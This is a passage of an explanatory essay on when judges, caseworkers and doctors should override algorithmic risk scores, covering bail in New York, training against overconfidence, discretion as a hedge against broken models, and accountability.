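Requiring a written reason for each override would make overrides more useful as examples. If judges jailed some defendants as a "threat to a witness", a court could check whether similar defendants released by other judges caused trouble and, if so, add that factor to its risk score. There is much less reason to think that writing a reason makes the override itself wiser. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) describes a 1978 experiment in which people asked to cut into the line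 for a copying machine. Saying "because I need to make copies" worked as well as giving a real reason. The paper uses this result to question explanations from algorithms, but a supervisor who reads a judge's reasons could be just as easy to satisfy.

### Training people to override better

Training would be attractive if it could turn weak judges into strong ones. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which extra facts to consider, such as a defendant's finances when setting money bail, but they did not test such training.

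The fact-checking experiment suggests that training should depend on which mistake people make. When participants said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29 percent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while teaching participants to give the AI's estimate its proper weight would have raised it by only 0.1. Teaching them only to trust the algorithm more would therefore not correct their main error. Radiologists, by contrast, gave their own readings about the right weight and the AI's far too little. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overrate themselves.

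### Why a court might keep discretion anyway

Even if overrides worsen a measured outcome on average, that doesn't settle whether to abolish discretion, partly because people disagree about the goal. In homelessness services, the official rule may favor the neediest households, while funders reward the agency for keeping people housed, which favors households that need less help. A caseworker may be able to serve both goals only through overrides. But discretion also allows aims that nobody would defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Virginia judges' departures from the sentencing score varied with defendants' age, marital status, employment and race. There is a long tradition of leniency toward young defendants, but no similar justification for treating Black defendants more harshly.

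Bad algorithms are a stronger reason to value human judgment. Ludwig and Mullainathan, who helped design New York's current bail score, argue that criminal justice algorithms often fail because people build them carelessly. Agencies use crime-risk scores to decide who gets a social program, when they need to know whom the program would help. Vendors know more about their products than the agencies that buy them, and no regulator requires trials like those for new drugs. New York used one bail score from 2003 until 2019, and by then it showed signs of misjudging risk differently by race.

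Discretion can work as insurance against a broken algorithm. Suppose overrides raise misconduct by 2.5 points when the algorithm works, but prevent a rise of 20 points when it is badly broken. Keeping discretion lowers expected misconduct if the chance of a broken algorithm is above 2.5/22.5, or about 11 percent. This protection depends on people being able to tell when the score is wrong, as the Allegheny hotline workers often could. Regular checks of the scores against outcomes might give the same protection with smaller losses.

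Ludwig and Mullainathan conclude that a fragile algorithm is easier to repair than a fallible person. The older New York score recommended release for 32 percent of Black defendants and 41 percent of white defendants. The new score recommended it for 83.9 and 83.5 percent, respectively. Judges who received these nearly equal recommendations still favored white defendants by 3 percentage points. Once the score improved, the judges' overrides were the weaker part of the system, at least on this measure.

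A new law or a new drug can also make a model trained on old cases obsolete, even though its predictions may remain confident. The people handling the cases may notice the change first, but they are also prone to see change where there is none, like the bail judges who became harsher for a few shifts after one shocking case. A court would therefore want to check whether outcomes had shifted before relying on its judges' sense that they had.

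The remaining argument is accountability. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that a person jailed partly because of an algorithm deserves a better explanation than "the algorithm is complicated." A judge can give reasons, and a higher court can reverse her, but this protects the defendant only if the judge actually made the decision. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) warns that a person can remain formally responsible while the system shapes what she notices and how confident she feels. The paper adds that research on oversight usually focuses on the official who uses the system and neglects the person it affects.

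Rote oversight may be especially weak. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations. Someone who approves hundreds of scores a day can take the blame for errors she had no real chance to catch. A quick appeal to a judge with time to read the whole file might protect a defendant more than a reviewer with nominal power to override every score.

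### When models can read the notes

Much of the information that only people had in the older studies was unavailable to the algorithms because they were so limited. Points tables could not process a police officer's account or an electrocardiogram. Ludwig and Mullainathan suggested in 2021 that courtroom transcripts and video might capture some of what judges respond to. Alur and colleagues' method can use a doctor's free-text notes instead of a yes-or-no opinion. Current models can process all of these, so people may have since lost an advantage they had in studies from the 2010s.

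A more capable model does not automatically have the information that only the human can see, though. It will make better use of a patient's chart, but it can't account for her wincing when she sat down unless someone writes that down or a camera records it. If hospitals rely on doctors' notes to supply this information, they will still be paying for observation, the part of the job that people did well even in early studies comparing them with formulas. And if doctors stop looking closely because the model makes the decisions, their notes will get worse.

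Giving a model more information also gives it more chances to learn the wrong things. Video of a hearing shows the defendant's manner, which may be one of the distractions that make judges inconsistent. A model trained to predict judges' decisions would copy their reaction to that manner, while one trained on outcomes could learn to ignore it if it has no predictive value. A model given doctors' notes could also repeat the doctors' suspicions, as Epic's first sepsis model seems to have done.

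Agrawal and colleagues name two further limits. Some events, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, are too rare for a machine to learn from, however well it records them. People may also refuse to share facts with a machine. A defendant might tell a lawyer about an illness but not want it in a permanent database.

Their 2018 paper treats payoff judgment as something only humans can do, at least for now. That assumption looks weaker now that a language model can ask a patient how she weighs a stroke against a serious bleed, and can spend more time on the question than a doctor with ten minutes. The answer would still be the patient's own. In a bail hearing, the people affected want different things, and someone has to decide how much a defendant's liberty counts against a stranger's safety. A model could predict what most judges or voters would say, but whether that prediction should settle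 the matter depends on who has the right to decide, which greater accuracy would not resolve.
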